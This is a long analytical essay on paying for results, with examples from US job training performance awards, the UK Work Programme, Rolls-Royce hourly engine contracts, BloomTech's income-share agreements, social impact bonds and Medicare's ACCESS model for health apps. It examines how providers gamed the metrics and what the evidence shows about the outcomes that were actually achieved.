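To learn whether a metric tracks a service's effect, researchers need to know what would have happened without the service, which usually takes a randomised trial. In the late 1980s the US government ran one on its largest job training scheme. Researchers later used it to compare the measures used to award training centres extra money with the training's effect on people's earnings. Aircraft engine makers can charge airlines for each hour an engine flies, a result that is much easier to measure.

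### Awards for getting people into jobs

The Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 (JTPA) let more than 620 local centres decide whom to train and how. It aimed to raise the earnings of poor people and others with serious barriers to work, and to reduce their reliance on welfare. The Department of Labor judged centres largely by how many trainees had a job on the day they left the programme, and at what wage. A successful centre could receive as much as 20% to 30% on top of its regular budget (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2002, *The Performance of Performance Standards*). Staff couldn't take the money as bonuses, but the centre could spend it more freely than its other funds.

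The true effect of training is what someone earns over the rest of their working life, minus what they would have earned without it. The job rate on leaving day ignores both the later years and the counterfactual. Suppose two people apply for one place:

| Applicant | Chance of a job without training | Chance with training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk who lost a job last month | 75% | 80% | 5 points |
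| Person out of work for three years | 15% | 40% | 25 points |

Training the second person does five times as much good, but training the clerk raises the centre's job rate more. Choosing the clerk is called cream-skimming. The department tried to discourage it by adjusting each centre's target for the local job market and the kinds of people the centre served, but this helped only with differences that the formula included.

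### Choosing when a trainee leaves

Centres could also improve their rate without changing whom they trained. Courty and Marschke (2003) explain in *Making Government Accountable* that the rate counted only people who had formally left. Under an earlier programme, some centres had kept people on their books for two or three years after last seeing them. JTPA therefore made centres remove anyone who had received no training for 90 days.

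The centres adapted by choosing when to remove trainees from their rolls. If trainees had a job when their training ended, the centre usually removed them that day. If they found one in the next 90 days, it removed them when the job began. It kept the rest until the 90 days ran out. Courty and Marschke estimate that job rates would have been about 20% lower if centres had reported everyone on the last day of training, so a centre that reported 65% would have reported 52%.

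Some of this waiting was reasonable, since a trainee who finds work after two months may well have benefited from the training. The centres' behaviour at the end of the financial year is harder to defend. Suppose a centre has a target of 64%, has already reported 200 leavers, and still has 15 unemployed people on its books.

| Leavers with jobs so far | Rate if it holds back the 15 | Rate if it reports them now | Better choice for the centre |
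|---|---|---|---|
| 140 of 200 | 70% | 65% | Report them, since it still passes |
| 130 of 200 | 65% | 60% | Hold them back until next year |
| 100 of 200 | 50% | 47% | Report them, since it has failed anyway |

Centres tended to follow this pattern, which did not help the 15 people. The centres that timed exits most also produced the smallest earnings gains. In *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (2004), Courty and Marschke conclude that the practice harmed the programme's real goal, probably by taking staff time away from training. Another possible explanation is that badly run centres were both worse at training and more likely to game the system.

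In 1990 the department began to measure trainees' work and earnings over the three months after they left the programme. Courty and Marschke surveyed the centres from the trial, and nine of the eleven administrators who answered this part of the survey said that case managers now followed people through those months. Some centres offered childcare, transport or clothing allowances, and case managers pressed employers to keep people until the third month. The administrators said that contact ended after that. The extra help was probably useful to many trainees, but how long it lasted still depended on the measurement period.

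The department also dropped a measure of cost per job because it discouraged longer training. Courty and Marschke argue that payers should expect to keep revising their metrics, since the people who run a programme know more about how to influence the numbers than the people who design the metrics.

*A General Test of Gaming* proposes a way to detect gaming by comparing how closely a metric follows the true goal before and after the payer starts to reward it. If the correlation falls, gaming is a likely explanation, and the paper's data from a public organisation fit this pattern. A shop could run a similar test on an AI support agent by recording resolutions for a few months before paying for them, and surveying customers before and after payment starts.

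### Did the paid measures match the real gains?

Sixteen centres volunteered for the trial. They chose applicants as usual, then a lottery decided which of them could enter the programme and which had to stay out for 18 months. The trial took seven years and cost more than $21 million, by one estimate Courty and Marschke cite. Over 30 months, the offer of a place raised women's earnings by $1,837 and men's by $1,599, but did not raise the earnings of young people who had left school, according to *Review of Recent Pilot, Demonstration, Research, and Evaluation Initiatives* (2003).

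Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011), in *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?*, used the trial to find out whether the people who looked best on the paid measures were the ones who gained most. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without training, so they compared groups. They divided the adults into 43 overlapping groups by characteristics such as age, education, training centre and time since their last job. For each group they calculated

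effect = average outcome with access to training − average outcome without it

and adjusted it for people who won a place but never enrolled. They then tested how well each group's average job rate or wage predicted its effect. With four paid measures, four long-run effects, and men and women separately, this made 32 comparisons.

The paid measures barely predicted the programme's effects. They explained between 0% and 12% of the variation in those effects, with a median of about 2%, or a correlation of 0.14. In 20 of the 32 comparisons the relationship was negative, so groups that looked better tended to have gained less. The strongest correlation, −0.35, was between women's wages on leaving the programme and its effect on their employment over 18 months. Job rates were positively related to the effects in seven of eight comparisons for men, but negatively related in seven of eight for women.

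The 1990 reform doesn't seem to have fixed this. Measures taken three months after people left usually predicted the effects less well than measures taken on the day they left. One possible reason is that good training can lead people to study further, which lowers their earnings at first and raises them later.

The correlations are low partly because the samples were small, and random error in each group's estimated effect would hide some of any real relationship. But four of six other studies reached much the same conclusion, and the other two were mixed. The study most favourable to short-term measures covered a single course that trained similar people as home health aides, so these measures may work better for narrow programmes. Heckman and colleagues acknowledge that the trial also can't show whether the awards made staff work harder for everyone.

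Cream-skimming wasted less money than critics feared. Among women, the estimated gain from training was roughly $800 over 18 months throughout the range from the 20th to the 90th percentile of earnings, so choosing stronger candidates within that range made little difference to the total benefit. This estimate assumes that training doesn't change how people rank against each other. Even if the estimate is right, cream-skimming could deny places to people the law was meant to help, since the law required centres to serve those "most in need" as well as those who could benefit. Barnow and Smith point out that rewarding centres for serving hard cases is fairly easy, because the payer only has to record who takes part.

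### Higher fees for harder cases

The UK tried paying more for harder cases in its Work Programme, which ran from 2011 to 2017. The government paid companies and charities mainly for getting unemployed people into lasting work, and let these providers choose their methods. The programme served nearly two million people, cost £2.9 billion, and recorded 630,000 jobs that lasted 13 or 26 weeks, according to the Cabinet Office's *The Work Programme Evaluation 2020*. Requiring jobs to last made the metric much harder to game than one that counted jobs held for a single day.

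The most a provider could earn ranged from about £3,800 for a young jobseeker to about £13,700 for some people who had spent years on sickness benefits. Providers couldn't refuse the people the job centre sent them, but they could decide how much to spend on each. Apart from the approximate fees, the figures below are invented. They show why even a fee three times as large may not be enough.

| | Nearly ready for work | Far from ready |
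|---|---|---|
| Fee for a lasting job | £4,400 | £13,700 |
| Chance of one with basic help | 30% | 3% |
| Chance after spending £1,000 more | 60% | 8% |
| Extra income the provider can expect | £1,320 | £685 |
| Profit from the extra help | £320 | −£315 |

The provider makes more money by giving the second person only basic help, a practice called parking. A fee above £20,000 would make the extra help profitable, but the government would also have to pay it for the 3% who would have found work with basic help. The fee depended on broad categories such as age and type of benefit, so providers could still favour the people in each category who were easiest to get into work.

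In 2014 the National Audit Office, which examines government spending, reported that providers planned to spend less than half of what they had proposed in their bids on each person in the harder-to-help groups. It also found that the programme was performing about as well as the schemes it had replaced.

The programme cost about £4,600 per job, but that count includes people who would have found work anyway. If 315 of every 1,000 people found lasting jobs and 245 of them would have done so without the programme, each additional job cost about £21,000.

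The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) ran the programme and published an evaluation, *The Work Programme*, in 2020. It tried to estimate what would have happened without the programme by comparing participants with similar people who had not taken part. DWP reported that participants spent 70 fewer days on out-of-work benefits and that the programme returned £3.21 for every £1 spent. These are good results, though matching people on their records can miss differences such as motivation.

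The evaluation also covered only the largest group, people aged 25 or over who had been on jobseekers' benefits for a year, as FE News reports. So it can't show whether the higher fees worked for people with long-term illnesses. Because it compared the programme with no programme, it is better evidence for the help people received than for how the government paid for it. The same providers might have done as well on a fixed fee. Koning and Heinrich (2013) note that some governments returned to fixed payments after similar contracts raised measured results but distorted providers' behaviour.

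### Engines by the hour

Airlines traditionally paid for engine repairs by the part and the hour of labour, so a maker could earn more from an engine that broke down often. Rolls-Royce pioneered a contract in which the airline pays a fee for each hour flown and the maker covers the repairs. Serguei Netessine, a professor who has studied these contracts, told Knowledge at Wharton that "you pay for the equipment when it works."

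Flying hours are hard to fake because people other than the engine maker already count them. The airline needs the count for its schedule, and aviation rules require maintenance after a certain number of hours. The airline also has no reason to fly extra hours, since that would increase its bill. The maker's main way to raise the number is to keep the engines working, which is what the airline wants.

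The contract could still make engines less reliable, because an airline that doesn't pay for repairs may take less care. Airlines that use their engines hard also have more reason to choose the contract, just as people who expect to need treatment have more reason to buy health insurance. A simple comparison of the two contracts could therefore be misleading.

Guajardo, Cohen and colleagues (2012) tried to correct for this in *Impact of Performance-Based Contracting on Product Reliability*, using Rolls-Royce's records from 2002 to 2007. They studied 305 engines belonging to 48 customers. Each engine had needed at least one unplanned removal for repair. They measured reliability as the average number of flying hours per unplanned removal.

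| Comparison | Extra hours under the hourly contract |
|---|---|
| Plain averages (6,575 against 6,016) | 559 |
| Adjusted for differences such as engine age and fleet size | 30 |
| Also adjusted for who chose the contract | 2,525 |

For the last row, Guajardo and colleagues first modelled which customers would choose the hourly contract, using facts such as fleet size and region. They then used the part of each choice that the model didn't explain to correct for hidden differences between customers. Customers with hidden reasons to choose the hourly contract also tended to have engines that failed sooner, as one would expect if heavy users were buying protection. With this correction, the researchers estimate that the contract improved reliability by 25% to 40%.

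Part of the improvement seems to come from more planned maintenance. Engines on hourly contracts averaged 0.56 planned removals, against 0.35 for the others. But the contract still had an effect after the researchers adjusted for this, so Rolls-Royce may also have done more careful work at each visit.

The result depends heavily on the correction for hidden differences. No lottery or outside event moved customers between contracts, so the researchers had to assume how those differences were distributed. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 882 to 4,168 hours. Earlier evidence was mixed. In a 2008 aerospace survey, 33% of respondents said they had evidence that such contracts improved performance or lowered cost, 36% said they didn't, and the rest said it was too early to tell. Still, the study makes it fairly likely that the contracts improved reliability, and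 there is little sign of the gaming found in job training.

Comparisons of AI support agents across different contracts will have the same problem. If shops whose customers ask unusually difficult questions prefer to pay per resolution, their agents will look worse than those on flat fees, even if the pricing has improved them.

### Coding schools and graduates' pay

BloomTech, formerly Lambda School, sold online courses in programming and data science that usually lasted six to nine months. Instead of paying about $20,000 upfront, students could promise the school a share of their future income. The *Consent Order* (2024) from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, describes the terms. Graduates with a related job paying more than $50,000 a year owed 17% of their income until they had made 24 monthly payments or paid $30,000. The obligation ended after five years.

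BloomTech told students that it got paid only when they did. A student who found a $60,000 job would pay $850 a month, or $20,400 in total, and one who never found a qualifying job was supposed to pay nothing.

But according to the CFPB, the school often sold these contracts to investors soon after students signed them, typically for $7,000 to $10,000 each. It earned far more from these early sales than from graduates' payments on the contracts it kept. Suppose half of its students found $60,000 jobs. If the school raised that to 60%, it would earn an average of $2,040 more per student on contracts it had kept, but nothing more on those it had sold. Better results might raise the price of later contracts, but only if investors paid attention to those results.

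The school also advertised job placement rates far above the real ones. It claimed that 86% of students found jobs within six months, and from 2019 that at least 71% did, but it reported about 50% to investors. For 2020 graduates, the rate in the first half of 2021 was about 30%. The chief executive, Austen Allred, tweeted that one group had achieved 100%, and later admitted in a private message that the group had only one student. BloomTech recognised internally that it could profit by enrolling more students while placing fewer than half of them in qualifying jobs.

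The CFPB permanently banned the school from consumer lending and banned Allred from student lending for ten years. It fined Allred $100,000 and the school $64,235, after taking into account that the school couldn't afford more. It also cancelled some graduates' contracts. The school and Allred agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

The payment trigger was fairly sound, since graduates owed nothing until they earned a real salary. But students chose the school partly because of a placement rate that it calculated itself, and the school could pass the risk of failure to investors. A buyer who is told that a provider is paid only for success should therefore ask whether the provider can sell the risk of failure to someone else.

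### When is a result worth paying for?

The engine contracts had several advantages that job training lacked.

| | Job training under JTPA | Work Programme | Engines by the hour | Income-share courses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's control over the result | Partial | Partial | High, though airlines affect wear | Partial |
| Counterfactual | Unknown without a trial | Estimated years later | A failed engine doesn't fly until repaired | Unknown |
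| Delay before payment | Short, but the benefits take years | Months | Short | Up to five years, unless the school sells the contract |
| Faking the metric | Easy, by changing the exit date | Harder, since the job must last | Very hard | Hard for salaries, easy for advertised rates |

The most important difference may be what would have happened without the provider. A failed engine won't fly again until someone repairs it, but many unemployed people find work without help, so a payer who rewards every job also pays for jobs the provider had nothing to do with.

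Measuring results early is useful only if the benefit arrives quickly. JTPA's original measure was available on the day a trainee left, but it was a poor guide to the person's earnings two years later. Measuring later would have given better information about each trainee, but centres would have waited years for their awards, by which time the job market could have changed and staff could have moved on.

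An online shop's customer service agent is like the engine in that its provider controls most of the answer and the customer usually knows within days whether the problem is solved. But the customer might have found the answer on the shop's website anyway, and a provider can easily get customers to stop replying without helping them. An agent that keeps the shop's website running is a closer match. The provider could charge for each hour the site works, and the shop could check the bill with its own monitoring software.

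## Did social impact bonds buy better outcomes?

Work Programme providers had to pay their staff for months before the government paid them for getting someone into a lasting job. A large company can afford that, but a small charity usually can't. A social impact bond avoids this problem by having investors pay for a social programme in advance. A government or donor repays them, usually with a profit, if the programme meets its targets, but they can lose their money if it doesn't.

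### Who pays whom

In August 2012, Goldman Sachs announced the first social impact bond in the United States, a $9.6 million loan to fund therapy for 16- to 18-year-olds in New York City's Rikers Island jail. Olson and Phillips, who worked on or near the deal at Goldman, describe it in *Rikers Island*. Goldman lent the money to MDRC, a non-profit that managed the project, and MDRC paid a charity called the Osborne Association to run the therapy. The Vera Institute of Justice, the independent evaluator, would measure how much the programme reduced returns to jail. The city would pay MDRC according to the result, and MDRC would repay Goldman. Bloomberg Philanthropies, the foundation of then-mayor Michael Bloomberg, guaranteed $7.2 million of the loan.

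The city's payment schedule and the guarantee together determined what Goldman would receive:

| Fall in returns to jail | City pays | Guarantee pays | Goldman's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 8.5% | $0 | $7.2 million | −$2.4 million |
| 8.5% | $4.8 million | $4.8 million | $0 |
| 10% | $9.6 million | $0 | $0 |
| 13% | $10.4 million | $0 | $0.8 million |
| 20% or more | $11.7 million | $0 | $2.1 million |

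Goldman would get back exactly what it had lent for any result from 8.5% to just under 11%. A better result within that range would help the teenagers and save the foundation money, but would not earn the bank any more.

### Rikers Island: no effect

Nearly every teenager who stayed in the jail for a week or more was offered the therapy, so Vera had no untreated group from the same year. It compared teenagers who entered in 2013 with similar ones who had passed through between 2006 and 2010, matching them on 34 characteristics. Crime and policing had changed in the meantime, so Vera also tracked 19-year-olds, who were too old to take part:

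effect = change among 16- to 18-year-olds − change among 19-year-olds

For example, if days back in jail fell by 12% in the younger group and 11% in the older one, the programme would get credit for only one percentage point. The two groups actually followed similar trends, and the Vera Institute of Justice's *Rikers Adolescent Behavioral Learning Experience Evaluation Fact Sheet* reports that the programme did not reduce reoffending.

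Olson and Phillips had cited a review of 58 studies as evidence that this kind of therapy works. At Rikers, 87% of the teenagers who stayed at least a week attended a session, but only 44% of participants reached one of the programme's key milestones. Many may have had too little therapy for it to help.

The programme ended a year early, after Goldman had lent $7.2 million. Goldman lost $1.2 million and the foundation covered the other $6 million, five-sixths of the loss. In *What We Learned From the Nation's First Social Impact Bond*, James Anderson of Bloomberg Philanthropies and Phillips, who had led Goldman's investment, argue that the bond worked even though the therapy didn't, because taxpayers did not have to pay for it. That is a fair point, and under an ordinary grant the city might never have learned that the programme had failed. But Goldman was protected from most of the loss.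 Even a fourth year would have raised its possible loss only to $2.4 million, or 25% of its loan, according to ImpactAlpha's *The prison reform fail that shocked the social impact bond market*. Rikers therefore shows little about whether private investors would take this kind of risk by themselves.

### Peterborough: a payment that depended on the method

The world's first social impact bond began in 2010 at Peterborough prison in eastern England. Seventeen investors, most of them charitable foundations, committed £5 million to help men leaving the prison after sentences of less than a year. The project, called the One Service, helped them with housing, benefits and training for up to 12 months.

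The men could refuse this help, but the evaluation counted the reconvictions of every eligible man, including those who refused. So the service couldn't improve its result by choosing the easiest cases, as the American job centres could. Investors would be paid early if reconvictions fell by 10% in any one group of about 1,000 men, or at the end if they fell by 7.5% overall.

*Peterborough Social Impact Bond* (Jolliffe and Hedderman, 2014) compared the first group of 936 men with 9,360 men from other prisons who were similar in age, ethnicity and criminal record. The Peterborough men averaged 1.42 reconvictions in the year after release, 8.4% fewer than the others' 1.55. That reduction was too small for early payment, though 23 fewer reconvictions out of 1,330 would have been enough. The second group also narrowly missed early payment, with a reduction of 9.7%. But the combined reduction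 was 9.0%, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Social Impact Bond Payment by Results Pilot at HMP Peterborough*, so the investors got their money back. They also earned just over 3% a year, according to *Peterborough Social Impact Bond shown to cut reoffending and make investor returns* (2017) by Barrow Cadbury Trust, one of the investors.

As with the Work Programme, the matching could have missed differences between the groups, including the area a man returned to. When the assessors tried the method on men who had left prison in 2008, before the service existed, the Peterborough group had about 4% fewer reconvictions than its matches. That difference could have been chance, or it could mean that the service caused only part of the later fall.

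The estimates were also imprecise. *HMP Peterborough Social Impact Bond* (Dorsett, 2017) reports that a second team, which included Dorsett, could not reproduce the 8.4% figure and got 2.6%. Averaging that with the second group's 9.7% gives about 6%, at which the investors would have received nothing. Dorsett's own estimates for the first group were about a 7% fall, with a confidence interval from a 17% fall to a 3% rise. For the second group, changing the rule about which men to include moved the estimate from 6.7% to 12.7%. None of these differences is statistically significant, but under a contract with a fixed threshold they can determine whether investors are paid.

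The service probably did some good, since nearly every estimate shows a benefit, but the evidence is much weaker than a headline of "9% against a target of 7.5%" suggests.

The scheme was due to run until 2017, but the government changed the probation system before then. From 2015, all prisoners with short sentences would get compulsory supervision, which duplicated the service and left no unsupervised men for comparison. The ministry paid an ordinary fee for the service to cover a third group of prisoners.

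### Utah: how many would have needed help anyway?

In 2013, Goldman Sachs and the investor J.B. Pritzker began funding preschool places for children from poor areas of Utah. They put in $7 million over five years, and 2,681 children attended. *Investing in Our Future*, by Dubno, Innocenti and Terpstra, explains how the contract worked. All three were involved in the project, and Innocenti helped develop its financial model and tracked the results.

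Every child took a vocabulary test on entering preschool. Those who scored very low, as only about 3% of children nationally do, formed a high-risk group. The investors were paid for each school year, up to sixth grade, that a child in this group went without special education. The payment was 95% of what the state would have contributed to that child's special education. For the first intake, the state's contribution was $2,607 per child.

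According to HuffPost's *Why This Preschool Just Wrote Goldman Sachs A Check*, 110 of the first 595 children in the preschool programme were expected to need special education without it, and only one did. The investors received about $260,000. Nine experts who later reviewed the programme for The New York Times questioned the assumption behind the 110. New America's *"Pay for Success" Gaining Traction as ECE Funding Option* explains that nobody had good evidence of how many of these children would have needed special education without preschool.

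The true saving for one year is

saving = (children who would have needed special education − children who did) × $2,607

and it changes enormously with the first number:

| Flagged children who would have needed it | Number avoided | Saving | 95% share for investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 110 | 109 | $284,000 | $270,000 |
| 81 (74%) | 80 | $209,000 | $198,000 |
| 33 (30%) | 32 | $83,000 | $79,000 |
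| 11 (10%) | 10 | $26,000 | $25,000 |
| 1 (1%) | 0 | $0 | $0 |

The children, the preschool and the recorded result are the same in every row. The contract effectively used the top row, because it paid for every flagged child who stayed out of special education.

Dubno and colleagues defend the test with a separate study in which 74% of children with similarly low scores later received special education. But that study used a different test, and 34% of the children who scored above its cut-off also received special education, so its schools may have placed more children in special education overall. In Utah, the flagged children used special education less than other low-income children until second grade, and about as much from third to sixth. Preschool may have reduced high-risk children's risk to an ordinary level, or the test may have flagged many children whose risk was ordinary to begin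 with. For example, a test of English vocabulary can give a low score to a child who speaks another language at home.

The contract also removed children from the high-risk group if staff identified them as needing special education during preschool. This excluded some of the children most likely to cost the investors money. Dubno and colleagues say the state couldn't identify children who had never attended preschool, so it couldn't build a comparison group from its records. But the programme had a waiting list, so a lottery for places would have created a comparison group.

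Paying when children avoid special education could lead schools to withhold it from children who need it. The design guarded against this by letting only the evaluator know which children were in the high-risk group, so neither teachers nor investors could single them out.

Investors earned the maximum return, a little over 7%, on the second and third intakes before those children finished sixth grade. The project also helped persuade Utah to fund preschool directly, and by 2023 that funding was $12 million a year, half of it federal money. That funding may have done far more for children than the bond, and it didn't depend on the 99% success rate being right.

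A shop could make Utah's mistake by paying an AI provider for every phone call the provider's agent prevents. If 1,000 customers use the agent and 50 of them phone afterwards, the provider could claim 950 prevented calls. But if only 300 would have phoned without the agent, it prevented 250 calls.

### Educate Girls: a lottery between villages

In a development impact bond, a donor rather than a government repays the investors. The charity Educate Girls used one in Rajasthan, India, to find out-of-school girls and improve teaching in village schools. The UBS Optimus Foundation provided about $270,000, and the Children's Investment Fund Foundation agreed to repay it if the results were good enough. Brookings (2018) gives the maximum repayment as $422,000, with about 80% of it depending on what children learned and the rest on how many girls enrolled.

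A lottery decided which villages got the programme, so differences in motivation or family background between the two groups of villages should have averaged out. The evaluator, IDinsight, tested children in both groups in Hindi, English and maths, and counted each step up a simple scale as one learning level. Its *Educate Girls DIB Final Evaluation Report* (2018) found that children in the programme's villages gained 8,940 more levels than those in the other villages, 160% of the target. The programme also exceeded its enrolment target.

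After two of the three years, the charity had reached only half of its learning target. Two people who worked on the project told Slobig (2018, *Safeena Husain on Breaking the Cycle of Illiteracy*) that gains averaged about 1,400 levels a year in the first two years, then jumped to nearly 6,000 in the last. Husain, the charity's founder, credits the jump to regular test results, which the charity used to see where children were falling behind. It then rewrote its curriculum and retrained its staff.

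This is the best evidence in any of the four cases that a programme worked, but it is weaker evidence that the bond improved the results, because a charity with a fixed grant and the same yearly tests might also have rewritten its curriculum. The late jump could partly reflect a push before the final test, and only testing the children again a year or two later would show how much of it lasted.

### What did the investors add?

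Social impact bonds multiplied after Peterborough. *The payment by results Social Impact Bond pilot at HMP Peterborough* (Disley, Giacomantonio and colleagues, 2015) cites a Brookings count of about 44 worldwide in 2015. Brookings counted more than 200 by 2022, and the UK alone has now launched 100. But most of the evidence, like the Work Programme evaluation, doesn't compare the bond with the same programme under an ordinary contract.

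Defenders of social impact bonds have plausible reasons to expect better outcomes, but Disley and colleagues conclude that most of the innovations at Peterborough were not necessarily due to the bond. They point out that projects without investors have had similar features. Peterborough staff told the researchers that they could quickly pay for a night's accommodation or phone credit, which might keep a man from becoming homeless in his first week out of prison. Managers brought in new charities when needs changed and used a shared database to follow each man's progress. The charities received fees or money upfront, so a bad result would not have bankrupted them.

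People close to the other projects are equally cautious. Dubno and colleagues say it is hard to tell whether the bond improved outcomes in Utah, where the preschools already had a good record. After the Educate Girls project, Brookings wrote that the field "still lacks rigorous evidence" comparing this kind of finance with other ways of paying.

The UK's Life Chances Fund was large enough to provide some evidence. It supported 29 social impact bond projects in England between 2016 and 2025, reaching more than 50,000 people with problems such as homelessness, unemployment and poor mental health. The Government Outcomes Lab at Oxford University evaluated the fund, and the *Life Chances Fund final report* (2026) examines how far each project achieved its planned outcomes and payments. This helps a council decide how much to budget, but a project can meet its plan because the plan was modest.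 For example, a homelessness project that planned to house 200 people and housed 220 would beat its target by 10%, but still do worse than an ordinary contract that would have housed 250.

### The cost of the contract

A payer can't pay for results until everyone agrees what the results are. The Peterborough bond needed six kinds of contract. Jolliffe and Hedderman then waited 11 months for an agreed list of prisoners and usable data. Because the prison had given the project wrong information, the project had helped 42 men who didn't qualify and missed 41 who did. The two sides disagreed about whom to count.

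Good measurement is expensive in a small project. The Educate Girls programme cost about $37 for each of its 7,300 children, and the evaluation cost nearly as much again, according to Devex's *The Educate Girls DIB exceeded its goals*. Spending that much can make sense for a trial whose lessons other programmes will use. If the evaluation were just a routine way to decide payment, the same budget could help almost twice as many children without it.

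Investors also have to be paid for the risk they take. Suppose a programme costs £1 million and has a 60% chance of success. The government pays nothing if it fails, but investors need £1.67 million if it succeeds just to break even on average, so the government's expected spending is still £1 million. If contracts and evaluation add £100,000, and a success is worth £2 million to the public, the investors' attention has to raise the chance of success by five percentage points to cover that. It might, but none of the four cases measured this effect.

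Critics also suspect that investors prefer safe targets and leave the risk to someone else. The Rikers and Utah projects support this suspicion. Goldman had a charity's guarantee at Rikers, and investors in Utah earned about 7% on a measure that counted almost every flagged child as a success in the first year. The criticism fits Peterborough poorly, because its investors had no guarantee, came close to losing their money and earned about 3%. However, most of them were charities, which may have been willing to accept a return that a bank would refuse.

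### The Better Futures Fund

The British government has decided to make much more use of social impact bonds, which the Department for Culture, Media and Sport now calls "social outcomes partnerships". In July 2025 the government announced the Better Futures Fund, which it describes as the largest of its kind in the world. The department's guide, *Better Futures Fund*, puts the fund at £500 million over ten years for up to 200,000 children, young people and their families, or about £2,500 per person if it reaches all of them.

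The department planned to open the fund to applications in July 2026, but the first round opened in September. That round is worth £39.8 million, according to Action Together's *Better Futures Fund*, and will support a few pilot projects. Most of the money will follow in a second round from summer 2027. Before then, the department could choose one service, such as help for children who are missing school, and pay for it through a bond in some areas and an ordinary contract in others, assigning the areas by lottery.

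## How are health apps paid for their patients' outcomes?

On 5 July 2026, Medicare began paying companies to treat long-term illnesses with apps, wearables and remote care. It pays part of the fee during the year and the rest only if enough patients improve. In Germany, where doctors have prescribed apps since 2020, a law ties at least a fifth of each negotiated price to performance. Patients use these products themselves, usually at home, so the two schemes are the closest existing test of outcome-based pricing for a consumer assistant.

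### What Medicare pays for

CMS's *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications* describes a voluntary ten-year scheme for people in traditional Medicare. CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* gives the prices and targets through 2027.

| Conditions | First year | Later years | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure, or two of: abnormal cholesterol, excess weight, prediabetes | $360 | $180 | Targets for blood pressure and weight, plus cholesterol and blood sugar where relevant |
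| Diabetes, moderate kidney disease or artery disease | $420 | $210 | Similar targets, adapted to these illnesses |
| Chronic muscle or joint pain | $180 | None | Better scores on questionnaires about pain and movement |
| Depression or anxiety | $180 | $90 | A fall of 5 points on a depression questionnaire or 4 on an anxiety one |

A patient who meets only some of the targets counts as a failure. For blood pressure, the upper reading must fall by 15 points or end below 130. So someone who starts at 160 meets the target at 145, which CMS considers a meaningful improvement but not the final goal.

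Medicare pays 80% of these amounts and the patient 20%, though a company can waive the patient's share. For depression, Medicare's share is $144. The company receives $12 a month for six months, then nothing more until Medicare has assessed the full year.

If at least half of a company's patients succeed, it receives everything. Below that, Medicare reduces the payment in proportion, but never by more than half. With 1,000 depression patients, the company would receive:

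| Patients who succeed | Medicare pays |
|---|---|
| 200 | $72,000 |
| 250 | $72,000 |
| 400 | $115,200 |
| 500 | $144,000 |
| 700 | $144,000 |

Between 250 and 500 successes, each additional one brings in $288, twice what Medicare pays for one patient. Outside that range, another success brings in nothing, so a company that expects 60% of its patients to succeed has no immediate financial reason to help the rest. However, CMS can remove companies with very poor results, and it plans to publish each company's results, adjusted for how ill its patients are. It also says the threshold will rise with each year of participation.

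### Who joined

CMS had accepted 160 organisations into its ACCESS model by September, including app developers and makers of wearables, according to Payerchin (2026), in *New Medicare ACCESS model aims to reward results, not volume*. In April, CMS's *MLN Connects Newsletter* (2026) reported that most had never served Medicare patients. Fierce Healthcare's *A deeper dive into the ACCESS Model* lists Doctronic, a start-up that offers an AI doctor, and the wearable maker Whoop among them. Acceptance didn't guarantee that a company would take part. Others are still joining, including Counsel Health (2026), which calls its care "AI-native" and plans to start in early 2027.

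ACCESS allows software to deliver treatment directly under a clinician's oversight, and every participant needs a doctor who is responsible for the care it provides. Pennic (2026) reports in *Withings Medical Launches AI-Backed Clinical Service for Continuous Chronic Disease Management* that Withings, which makes connected health devices, set up a service that combines them with a medical group. CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions* describes a pilot that lets ACCESS patients use some devices before the Food and Drug Administration has authorised them, if the patients consent and the maker collects data on safety and performance.

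Fierce Healthcare found that digital health companies disagreed about the prices and that many of the larger ones had stayed out of the programme. A fee of $180 a year is $15 a month, which buys very little of a therapist's time. Abe Sutton, who runs the CMS innovation centre, said at the September launch event that the rates require efficient use of technology. Similarly, according to the application document, payment by results is more practical for AI services because each additional patient costs little to serve.

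The American Academy of Family Physicians gave ACCESS cautious support in *CMS announces tech-driven alternative payment model* (2025) but asked for more clarity. Barr counts ACCESS among several new models that add financial risk faster than many clinics can prepare for it. Half of the fee is guaranteed, which limits that risk, and joining is voluntary. But voluntary programs tend to attract companies that expect to profit, as Medicare's earlier experiments did.

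ACCESS still pays for some activity, although Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said at the launch event, "When we pay for activity instead of outcomes, we get more activity." A patient's own doctor can charge about $30 for reviewing a company's updates, up to three times a year, plus about $10 once for helping the patient get started. In a notice titled *CMS is spreading the word on ACCESS* (2026), the pharmacists' association NCPA tells members that "just three patient engagements a year could earn you $100 per patient". That is more than half of what a company can earn for treating a patient's depression.

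There are no results yet. Companies can't submit a final result for even the first depression patients until January 2027, and the first full year of care ends that July. Medicare is already expanding the scheme to cover heart failure, chronic lung disease, substance use disorders and quitting tobacco from spring 2027 (Vaidya, 2026, *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027*). Private insurers covering 165 million Americans have pledged to adopt similar payments.

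### When patients would have improved anyway

People often look for help when they feel worst, and many would feel better a few months later without it. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Someone chosen for an unusually bad score will probably score closer to average next time.

Suppose a depression app has no effect, and each of its patients scores 14 on the depression questionnaire half of the time and 8 the other half. To join because of depression alone, patients need a score of at least 10, so they all join when they score 14. A year later, half of them happen to score 8, a drop of 6 points. This gives the app a success rate of 50%, exactly what it needs for full payment.

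The app would do worse if some patients disappeared, because ACCESS counts them as failures. But the company has some choice about when to take the final score. For depression and pain, it can report success up to 180 days before the year ends, and a later relapse doesn't cancel it. The original application document required a final result at the end of the year to make sure improvements lasted. If the company tests patients after about six, nine and twelve months and reports the first good score, each patient has three chances to succeed.

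| Patients who stay | Tests | Recorded success rate | Share of Medicare's full payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | One | 50% | 100% |
| 70% | One | 35% | 70% |
| 70% | Up to three | 61% | 100% |

The last row is calculated as if scores taken three months apart were independent. Real scores are more persistent, and many people with long-term depression don't swing between 8 and 14. Still, Medicare can learn little about an app from a 50% success rate unless it also knows how many similar patients improve without the app.

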